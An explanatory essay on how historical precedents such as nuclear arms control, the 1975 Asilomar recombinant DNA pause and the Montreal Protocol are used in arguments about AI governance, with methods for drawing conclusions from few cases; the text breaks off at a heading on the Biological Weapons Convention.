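# What a few historical cases can establish about governing transformative technologies

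## How precedents are used in arguments about AI

Governments have had to decide many times whether to ban, license, share or leave alone a powerful new technology. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now often appeal to these decisions, including those about atomic energy, genetic engineering and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. In such arguments, a precedent is a past episode of governing one technology that someone offers as a guide to governing another. The lesson is the general claim they draw from it, such as "rival powers can agree to limit a dangerous technology" or "scientists can regulate themselves".

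Precedents matter in arguments about AI because governments have little experience governing advanced AI and cannot try out several world regimes to see which works. But the usable precedents are few, and they differ from AI and from one another. Political scientists and historians have methods for learning from a small number of cases without concluding more than the cases support, and these methods work for arguments about AI as they do for arguments about wars or revolutions.

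### The three parts of an argument from precedent

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the second with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union to the brink of war over Cuba in 1962. He writes that the nuclear race stabilised during the arms control negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s. He therefore argues that Washington and Beijing should move quickly to a détente, a deliberate easing of tension between rivals, based on an AI arms control agreement. He also argues that they should use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software.

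Like nearly every argument from precedent, this one has three parts. The first is a description of a past case, in which the superpowers raced, frightened themselves, negotiated, and the race settled down. The second is a causal claim that the negotiated limits settled it. The third is a claim that the lesson transfers, so that similar limits would settle the race in AI. Speakers often run these together ("we did it with nuclear weapons"), which makes it hard to see which part a critic is attacking. The conclusion needs all three parts, so someone who is 90% sure of the description, 60% sure of the cause given the description, and 50% sure of the transfer given both should be only 27% sure that all three hold.

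Even Ferguson's description, which historians can check fairly directly, needs some care. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreement on strategic arms in 1972, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. If the race stabilised in the 1970s, it was in some other sense, perhaps that the two sides had fewer confrontations as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis.

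The causal claim is harder to settle. During the 1960s both superpowers put more of their missiles in submarines and hardened silos, where enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Each side then had less reason to attack first, with or without a treaty.

Ferguson's argument is riskiest where he applies the history to AI, because he reverses part of it. He writes that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up with the Americans. China has not caught up in AI, but Ferguson argues that it needs talks now precisely because it is behind, and so is vulnerable to a pre-emptive American move. Yet the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it accepted no limits. Ferguson's answer is that Harry Truman's government restrained itself in those years and that the present one shows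 far less sign of doing so. His advice about AI therefore depends on a claim about Truman's restraint that a reader could easily miss.

The newspaper columnist Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, sees an obstacle in the same treaties. The main Soviet-American and Russian-American agreements capped both sides at identical levels. Mahmood finds no example of two unequal states agreeing to terms that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. He attributes every such agreement either to parity or to one side's judgement that it could not win and should accept a worse position. He reports that some American policymakers want to exploit the second route by extending the American lead, now six to twelve months, to as much as two years, and then offering Beijing a deal before its position worsens further.

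So people have used one short list of treaties to argue for talking now, for widening the lead first, and for doubting that unequal rivals will sign much at all. They hardly disagree about what happened. They disagree about why the Soviet Union signed. (Mahmood's rule is also hard to refute as it stands, since one can always describe a treaty between unequals as the weaker side cutting its losses.)

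### The three standard precedents

Three episodes come up far more often than others. The oldest is the control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused and the plan was never adopted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was narrower. Five states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects the nuclear facilities of those other members.

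In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The year before, some leading researchers had asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The meeting agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk.

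The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments later tightened the cuts into a near-total phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

People with different concerns about AI cite different precedents. Those who worry about rival powers cite the nuclear one. Asilomar appeals to people who hope that researchers will restrain themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, held a conference at the same site in 2017 and named its list of AI principles after it. The ozone treaty attracts those who want a worldwide agreement that starts modestly and gets stricter, though the treaty's influence is sometimes indirect. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar,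 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September 2026 that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves most of the detailed limits for later. Garekar compares the idea with the 1992 climate convention, whose negotiators had followed the ozone example of a general convention in 1985 and limits in 1987.

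### What scholars take from the nuclear precedent

Researchers on AI governance have studied the nuclear case more thoroughly than any other. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, collected the works that use it. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". From the titles, abstracts and introductions, she selected works whose main aim was insight into the risks or governance of AI and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation about AI, and works whose only proposal was to apply existing treaties or law to particular AI applications, such as weapons.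 After adding some works from reference lists, she had 43.

Hatz sorts the 43 into four problem areas. One is the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Scholars who studied this period drew different conclusions about secrecy. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to get other physicists to keep their fission research secret, and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, and concluded that AI developers cannot count on a secret lead to give them time for last-minute safety work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and trust outside it.

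Writers on international security and strategy also use precedents. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without suffering ruin in return. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power is deterred from a bid for dominance because the other can attack its AI infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that rivals need a high degree of trust before they can share the more complex safety technologies, since each risks exposing sensitive information.

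Scholars writing about international institutions and agreements for AI often cite the IAEA, but most stress that a copy of it would not suit AI. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies play a leading role, and the technology changes faster than an agency can adapt. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that states could make verification no harder than what they have already managed in nuclear arms control, provided they focus on chips and prepare the methods in time.

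The remaining area is domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Scholars in this area study the regulator that licenses American reactors, rules that require operators to demonstrate safety in advance, liability law and accident reporting. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

A person who cites "the nuclear precedent" may therefore mean a secret weapons programme, a doctrine of deterrence, an inspectorate or a safety regulator, which have little in common except their connection to nuclear technology. Hatz also noticed that early works tended to study the 1940s, while more recent ones compare AI with later stages such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms control agreements. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may shift faster than researchers can study it.

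Hatz's selection rules limit what one can conclude from the 43 works. A work had to make a recommendation to be included, so a scholar who concluded only that the nuclear record offers nothing for AI was unlikely to appear. The review is therefore a good guide to the lessons scholars draw from that record, but not to how many scholars find it useful. Its search also used nuclear terms, so it cannot measure how often people cite Asilomar or Montreal. Hatz defends the analogy, arguing that several of its uses do not require the two technologies to be much alike.

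### Precedents in the politics of 2026

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. She quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for governance, because it was an effort to build a weapon quickly, and its admirers want to repeat the speed. Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, though she grants that they point to one real similarity. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies can likewise decide alone to release a model that others may use to cause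 harm.

Calls for an agency like the IAEA come from companies as well as governments. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the summit that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and respond rapidly to changing circumstances. In May 2026, OpenAI backed a US-led global governance body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Balakrishnan also cited the IAEA, along with the International Telecommunication Union, but as a model for setting common technical standards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development.

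Altman wants a rapid responder and Balakrishnan a standard-setter, and both point to the IAEA, which most people know for its inspectors. Such proposals tend not to explain what the IAEA achieved or which of its powers made that possible. Krawec (2026) takes a more useful approach in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessing one by one whether 24 verification tools used by the agency's safeguards department could apply to AI.

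Others draw on arms control more generally. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), written by the organisers of a new initiative, urges governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints.

In November 2026, news readers could also come across "the AI accord", a phrase that sounds like an arms control treaty. Mahmood's column uses it for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six AI firms signed on 29 September. The accord is a voluntary agreement about internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking into others in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI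 CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). No foreign government is a party, and Mahmood points out that nothing in the accord legally compels the signatories to act.

The accord resembles industry self-regulation more than arms control, so it is a mistake to cite it as proof that AI arms control has begun. Ferguson recalls that every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and he quotes Andy Hall's list of what makes such schemes effective: expert and independent assessment, a penalty for staying out, broad participation, and regulators, insurers or courts that give the assessments weight. The accord has auditors and a good share of the industry, but it lacks the legal backing.

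The agreements between Washington and Beijing are separate and more limited, and neither restricts what either country may build. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

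### The basic concepts, on one street

Suppose the residents of a town want a speed bump on their road. One of them points to Mill Street, where crashes fell from six a year to two after the council put in a bump two years ago. This argument from precedent combines a description (crashes fell after the bump was put in), a causal claim (the bump reduced crashes) and a transfer (a bump would also reduce crashes on the residents' road).

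Mill Street is a case, meaning one episode that somebody studies as an example of a wider class. The population is every street the residents mean their lesson to apply to, including streets where a bump made no difference and that nobody mentions at the meeting. The outcome is the result they want to explain, here the number of crashes.

The bump is a cause of that outcome if Mill Street would have had more crashes without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened on the same street in the same two years without the bump. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so the council can only estimate it. The old figure of six a year is one estimate, but a poor one if traffic was falling all over town. A similar street without a bump might give a better one.

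Now suppose Mill Street has an active parents' association. Its members lobbied the council for the bump, and they also drive slowly and walk their children to school. The association is then a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Some or all of the fall in crashes might have happened without the bump, so a street that adds a bump but has no such parents may see a smaller fall or none.

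Ferguson's argument has the same structure. His case is the Soviet-American nuclear rivalry, the outcome is the stabilising of the arms race, and the supposed cause is the negotiated limits. Missiles that could survive a surprise attack are a plausible confounder, since they may have both calmed the rivalry and led the two governments to negotiate. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues take a similar view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The counterfactual is the 1970s and 1980s with the same missiles but no treaties. The population might be all pairs of rival powers that could have limited a dangerous technology, and the Cold War supplies only one pair. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raise the same problem of a single-case sample about the early nuclear years.

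### The order of the steps

The order in which a person takes these questions matters. Residents who decide what counts as success only after seeing the figures for Mill Street can nearly always find some figure that improved, whether crashes, average speed or complaints to the council. A careful argument about AI goes in roughly this order:

1. State the lesson in full, with its cause, its outcome and its population.
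2. Define success, before looking at how the cases turned out.
3. List as many cases from the population as possible, including the failures and the forgotten ones, and only then choose which to study.
4. Look for causes, both by comparing cases with each other and by following the events inside a single case.
5. Estimate the counterfactual, and look for confounders. With a treaty, the first suspect is that the governments that joined were the ones that would have behaved well anyway.
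6. Allow for luck, since a reckless policy sometimes ends well and a sound one badly.
7. Check whether the cause could work on AI, and which conditions it would need there.
8. Say how confident the conclusion deserves to be, bearing in mind that a chain of uncertain steps is less certain than any one of them.

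## State exactly what the lesson claims

Ferguson's lesson, that negotiated limits settled the nuclear arms race, could mean at least five things. It could mean that limits can settle a race, that they usually do, that they always do, or that no race settles without them. It could also mean that races with limits turn out calmer, on average, than the same races would have been without them. If Ferguson is right about the cause, the Cold War proves that limits can settle a race, but it is very weak evidence that they usually do.

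Before choosing among these meanings, a person has to decide which events the lesson covers. Levy, in *Case Studies*, suggests asking of any case study "what is this a case of?" On the view Levy describes, the Cuban missile crisis is not itself a case, though different aspects of it can be. Similarly, the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for an international atomic authority, was both an attempt to give one body a monopoly over a technology and an offer from a country in the lead to a rival that was behind. Each description puts the plan in a different group of cases to compare it with.

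The next choice is the type of claim, because each type calls for different evidence.

| Type of claim | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Rivals can limit a valuable weapon | One sound case | No single case |
| Universal | No powerful technology is ever held back | A long record without exceptions | One exception |
| Necessary condition | Rivals agree to limits only if each could survive the other's attack and strike back | All the rivals that agreed were in that position | One agreement between rivals that were not |
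| Sufficient condition | Rivals in that position always agree to limits | All such rivals agreed | One such pair that did not |
| Frequency | Most attempts to limit a weapon fail | A count of successes and failures among all attempts | The same count |
| Average effect | Safety regulators reduce accidents | Fewer accidents than there would have been without them | As many accidents, or more |

### What a single case can settle

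One sound case is enough to prove that something is possible, so the main task is to check that the case is sound. The 1972 Soviet-American agreement is doubtful proof that rivals can limit a valuable weapon, because both countries kept adding warheads. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is better proof, because both destroyed a whole class of missiles they had already deployed.

The 1987 treaty also refutes the claim that rivals never give up weapons they value. Similar universal claims are common in arguments about AI, usually that nobody can hold back a technology that confers an advantage. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study of four technologies for the research organisation RAND, mentions another exception. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily dismantled them.

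A defender of the universal claim might reply that South Africa no longer had much use for the weapons, and that may well be true. But giving the same reply to every exception in effect defines a powerful technology as one that nobody gives up, and then no event could count against the claim.

Proving that success is possible answers people who think an AI treaty is hopeless, but a government deciding whether to spend years negotiating one will also want to know how often such attempts succeed.

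### How often, judging from three cases

A claim about how often something succeeds needs a denominator, the number of attempts, as well as the number of successes. Vermeer gives a rough denominator for nuclear weapons, which ten states have acquired out of dozens that could have. Most lessons for AI have no denominator or a very small one.

Suppose three attempts to govern a dangerous technology all succeeded. If each attempt independently has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all three succeed is *p*³. With a true success rate of 50%, that is 12.5%. Statisticians conventionally rule out a rate only if it would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, three successes in three cases are therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, where *p*³ equals 5%.

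Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for a different question, the chance that the next attempt succeeds. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives four out of five here, or 80%. The rule assumes that before seeing any cases, we considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The two figures are compatible because 80% is the best guess and 37% is the lowest rate that the record does not rule out.

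Longer records narrow the range slowly. Ten successes in ten attempts raise the lower limit on the success rate to 74%, and it takes 29 in a row to reach 90%. Pessimistic conclusions are limited in the same way. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and a single failure, such as the Baruch Plan, with one as high as 95%. All these figures assume that the cases are a random sample of the attempts, which famous precedents almost never are.

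Even a well-measured frequency doesn't show whether the policy made any difference. If eight in ten countries with a nuclear safety regulator have avoided a serious accident, perhaps eight in ten would have avoided one anyway. The claim that regulators reduce accidents is about an average effect, and supporting it requires an estimate of how many of these countries would have had a serious accident without a regulator.

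A claim about an average effect can also survive exceptions that would refute other claims. The political scientists Mahoney and Goertz contrast two research traditions. Qualitative researchers usually explain individual cases and think of causes as necessary or sufficient, while quantitative researchers estimate a cause's average effect across many cases. The two groups can therefore misunderstand each other when they discuss the same exception. If crashes rose on one street after the council put in a speed bump, that refutes the claim that bumps always reduce crashes, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they reduce crashes by a third on average.

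### Necessary and sufficient conditions

An outcome can't happen without a necessary condition, while a sufficient condition always brings it about. Boudreaux and colleagues treat the superpowers' vulnerability to each other as a necessary condition of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Someone could accept that and still deny that mutual vulnerability is sufficient for an agreement to limit nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan can each destroy the other's cities, but they have never agreed to cap their arsenals.

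A researcher can test whether mutual vulnerability is necessary for rivals to agree to limits by looking at the rivals that agreed and checking whether they were vulnerable to each other. Testing whether it is sufficient requires a different set of cases, the mutually vulnerable rivals, to see whether they agreed.

Necessary and sufficient conditions are easy to confuse. The political scientist Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, gives an example from research on deterrence. Richard Lebow examined 13 international crises in which one country tested another's commitment. According to deterrence theory, deterrence succeeds only if the defender has defined its commitment carefully, has communicated it, is able to defend it and is willing to. Eight of the crises met all four conditions, and deterrence still failed, so Lebow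 concluded that the theory was wrong. Dion replies that these eight crises show only that the conditions are not sufficient, which does not contradict the theory. The other five crises did not meet all four conditions, and deterrence failed there too, as the theory predicts. A direct test would have needed cases in which deterrence worked, but Lebow examined only crises in which it failed.

Dion then works out how many cases it takes to support a necessary condition. He compares two hypotheses. On one, the condition is necessary, so it is present in every case of the outcome. On the other, it is not necessary but is present in some share *q* of those cases anyway. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, then after *n* cases that all had the condition, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is necessary as

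1 / (1 + *q*ⁿ).

The answer depends heavily on how common the condition would be anyway:

| Cases, all with the condition | Probability it is necessary, if otherwise present in 50% of cases | Probability it is necessary, if otherwise present in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 89% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 74% |
| 28 | almost 100% | 95% |

(Dion's own table has 29 cases rather than 28 for the last figure, but his formula gives 28.)

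Dion's result is good news for people who study a few cases. If a condition would otherwise be present half the time, finding it in one case raises the probability that it is necessary from 50% to 67%. Starting from 10% instead of 50% increases the number of cases needed to reach 95% only from five to eight. A common condition is much harder to establish as necessary.

The calculation also assumes a strict condition, which a single real exception would refute. If the condition may be missing in 5% of cases, Dion finds that five cases are still enough when it would otherwise be present half the time, but more than fifty are needed when it would otherwise be present 90% of the time. Anyone who expects exceptions should therefore state how many the lesson allows. In *Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, Goertz and Haggard measure the strength of such a regularity as the percentage of cases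 that conform to it, and they insist on first defining the range of cases it covers.

### Conditions that are true and useless

Some necessary conditions are trivial. In Dion's example, a presidential election requires oxygen, but oxygen is also present when there is no election. Every arms control treaty likewise required governments that could send diplomats to meet each other. Such a lesson is true but gives no guidance, because the condition is nearly always present.

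Counting cases does not separate trivial necessary conditions, such as oxygen, from spurious ones. A school graduation has taken place before every presidential election, but nobody thinks elections depend on graduations. Dion notes that comparing years with and without elections does not help much. Oxygen and graduations are present in both, so the comparison would reject both, even though elections do require oxygen. Election-night television programmes would pass the test, though they do not make elections possible. Telling these conditions apart requires knowing how each could bring about the outcome.

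Vague definitions can make any condition trivial. Dion discusses the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that social revolutions happen only when the state is in crisis. Barbara Geddes tested it on Latin America, using defeat in war or loss of territory as the sign of a crisis, and found two revolutions without one, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979. She noted that a looser definition of external threat would cover both, but also dozens of cases with no revolution. Dion answers that those dozens are irrelevant to a claim of necessity. That is logically correct, but those cases show that the looser condition is common, so by Dion's own formula each revolution that had it would be much weaker evidence of necessity.

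### Analogies that do not depend on similarity

According to Hatz, the nuclear analogy remains useful despite the many differences between nuclear technology and AI. It supplies warnings about what not to do, and concepts such as deterrence and stability that help people describe a rivalry precisely even where AI works differently. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. A proposal for an international monopoly on AI computing hardware is easier to take seriously today because Niels Bohr could propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

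Others think even this goes too far. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs briefing *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* describes the same split among experts and sides with those who would borrow concepts from arms control.

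Hatz is right that these uses need less similarity, but they differ in how much evidence they need. A borrowed concept needs none until someone uses it to make a prediction, for example that "mutual assured AI malfunction" would keep the peace. Widening the range of policies requires only showing that something is possible, and one case is enough for that. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, show that the United States made international control of atomic energy its official proposal in 1946. A government can therefore seriously propose international control, though the same history has no example of rivals accepting it.

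Warnings need far more support. Hatz treats the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning against AI proposals that lock in technological advantages. Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson because they think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The warning includes a counterfactual claim, that the plan would have had a better chance on more equal terms, and a general claim, that other proposals which lock in an advantage will fail for the same reason.

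Both claims are open to doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to sink the plan. If they are right, more equal terms might not have saved it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty casts doubt on the general claim, because it locked in the advantage of five states and nearly every country still joined. The warning might be true if narrowed to offers made to a main rival that does not yet have the technology, but the Baruch Plan would then be the only case supporting it.

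Hatz adds that learning why a successful nuclear policy would *not* work for AI is a lesson too. That lesson also needs evidence about why the policy succeeded and whether the supposed difference between nuclear technology and AI is real. For instance, some people argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* objects that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that governments settled such thresholds by negotiation.

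### Two vague lessons, rewritten

Some published lessons cannot be false. One of Zaidi and Dafoe's nine lessons ends with the claim that policymaking "may develop in unexpected directions or for the expected reasons". Their paper supports this with detailed history, but no history could contradict it. Other lessons are only vague and can be repaired by choosing a type of claim and defining the terms.

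Vermeer writes that forging a consensus on norms is "critical to the success" of governing a technology. If "critical" means necessary, the study's four technologies seem to support this. Consensus accompanied the successes with nuclear technology, the internet, early encryption controls and recombinant DNA. It had faded by the time encryption controls collapsed, and it was missing when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. By Dion's formula, four successes with consensus imply a 94% probability that consensus is necessary if it would be present half the time even when unnecessary, but only 60% if it would be present 90% of the time.

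The higher figure of 90% seems more accurate, because "consensus" changes meaning from case to case. It covers governments agreeing that security should drive nuclear decisions, internet engineers agreeing to share their work openly, academics accepting some national security review of cryptography, and biologists agreeing on laboratory risks. With a definition this wide, it would be hard to find a success without some kind of consensus.

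One falsifiable version of the lesson is that *no voluntary pause in a line of research has held for six months unless most leading researchers in the field publicly agreed, when it began, that the work was too dangerous to continue without new precautions.* The pause on recombinant DNA experiments fits this claim. The pause of about a year, beginning in 2012, on experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals may be an exception, because the scientists who paused also defended the safety of their work.

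The other lesson comes from Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the Baruch Plan to superintelligent AI. Its author, who admits to being unsure which lessons matter most, offers this one: "International agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships." Hardly anyone would disagree, because "hard" has no threshold. The sentence combines a frequency with a comparison, and both can be made exact: *of the formal proposals since 1945 to limit a weapon by treaty, fewer than half led to a treaty in force within ten years, and the share was lower when at least one of the main parties was a dictatorship.*

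Either half of the claim could be wrong. The Baruch Plan now counts as one failure, while the 1972 and 1987 agreements with the same dictatorship count as successes if the proposals behind them were less than ten years old. To test the claim, someone would have to list the other proposals, including those that never led to an agreement and those made between democracies.

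## Define success before judging the cases

Under the rewritten lesson about weapons treaties, a proposal succeeded if it led to a treaty in force within ten years. The Biological Weapons Convention meets that test because it took effect in 1975, less than seven years after Britain proposed it. Yet the Soviet Union, which helped draft the convention, secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history after signing it. If success had meant that countries stopped making the weapon, the same treaty would count as a failure.

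People who cite precedents mostly use one of five yardsticks, often without saying which.

| Yardstick | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | Did the parties adopt a rule? | Empty promises count as successes |
| Rules obeyed | Did they keep to it? | Easy rules are easy to keep |
| Behaviour changed | Did they act differently because of it? | The answer depends on a guess about what they would have done otherwise |
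| Harm avoided | Did it prevent damage? | If the hazard was never serious, any rule looks good |
| Cost to research | How much useful work did it delay or stop? | A rule that does nothing costs nothing |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has already succeeded by the first yardstick, and nobody can yet judge it by the others.

Published definitions can also bias the count of failures. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a widely deplored outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. That fits the gene-edited babies of 2018, whose creator broke Chinese regulations. But the definition excludes disasters that happen while everyone follows the rules, or in fields without rules. A researcher who used it to compare strict and lax regimes might find fewer failures under the lax ones simply because they have fewer rules to break.

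### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1973 biologists could make recombinant DNA and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that genes from a tumour virus might end up in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and spread from there. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that July the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments they thought most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

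The pause lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar meeting of February 1975. The participants replaced it with four levels of containment, from minimal to high, and kept a few of the riskiest experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for the scientists it paid, based on their recommendations. It began relaxing them within three years. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

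The pause did very well by the first two yardsticks. Biologists agreed to it and then agreed on rules to replace it, and Vermeer notes that even the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar joined the consensus. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed, although many scientists protested. Compliance with the later guidelines was less complete. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were copying the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified.

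There is also fairly good evidence that the pause changed behaviour. Before the letter appeared, scientists had been asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to Time, some planned to use them for the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had voluntarily given up two years earlier. So some laboratories were ready to do the work and then held off.

The letter covered only certain experiments and the pause was short, but some biologists still thought it excessive. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos described three rival accounts of Asilomar at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting there. In one, it was a model of responsible self-government. In another, it needlessly disrupted good science. In the third, it was an elitist attempt by scientists to escape outside regulation.

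### What the critics count

The historians Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gave the fullest critical accounts. They argued that the organisers had framed the problem narrowly, as one of keeping organisms inside the laboratory, which biologists could claim to solve themselves. The agenda left out the deliberate use of the technique to cause harm, as Clark confirms, and the ethics of altering human genes. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the focus was "on the means, not the ends". Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers present, recalled in a Michigan Public report (2025) that concern about dangers had prompted the meeting but most participants were more excited about the research.

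The critics also credit Asilomar with a less admirable success, which was keeping outsiders from regulating the research. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate it. Scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

Local governments were harder to keep out. On the evening that the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes what followed. A review board met publicly twice a week through the autumn of 1976, under the threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Six other towns and cities worked out their own rules. Cambridge later became a centre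 of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently did not drive the research away, though with Harvard and MIT there, the city might have prospered under almost any rules.

According to the essay, scientists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. If that is right, the whole process from 1974 to 1977 may be a success while Asilomar alone is a poor precedent for self-regulation. Anyone who cites Asilomar to argue that AI companies need no outside rules is crediting the scientists alone with a result that city councils and a federal agency helped produce.

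Two reassessments written for the anniversary suggest other measures of success. One, Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025), argues that self-regulation of this kind protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. This is much harder to check than whether laboratories observed a pause, because it concerns decades of public opinion and people distrust scientists for many reasons.

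Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the original meeting with its successor. In 2025 some 300 participants produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants to be published. Signing an entreaty commits nobody to anything, whereas the scientists of 1975 made a promise that the NIH could turn into an official rule. Judged by agreement, 1975 was far more successful, but it was easier to agree in a room full of molecular biologists. The 2025 meeting included social scientists, artists and Indigenous organisations, and anyone who counts wide participation as part of success would rate it higher.

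### A hazard too small to test the rules

No known outbreak has come from the experiments that worried Berg's group. In the late 1970s NIH researchers tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into a laboratory strain of *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious to the mice than the virus itself. Results like this helped persuade the NIH to relax its guidelines.

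The absence of harm is therefore weak evidence that the rules were good. Suppose the hazard was serious, with a 30% chance of an outbreak under useless rules and a 3% chance under good ones. Someone who thought the rules were equally likely to be good or useless, and then saw no outbreak, should become 58% confident that they were good. If the hazard was tiny, with a 0.1% chance of an outbreak under useless rules and a 0.01% chance under good ones, the same observation should raise their confidence from 50% to only 50.02%.

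The scientists of 1974 could not have known how small the hazard was, so their caution may still have been wise. The episode supports the claim that researchers will give up attractive experiments for several months when respected colleagues ask them to, but it can't show that the containment levels would have held back a dangerous organism.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

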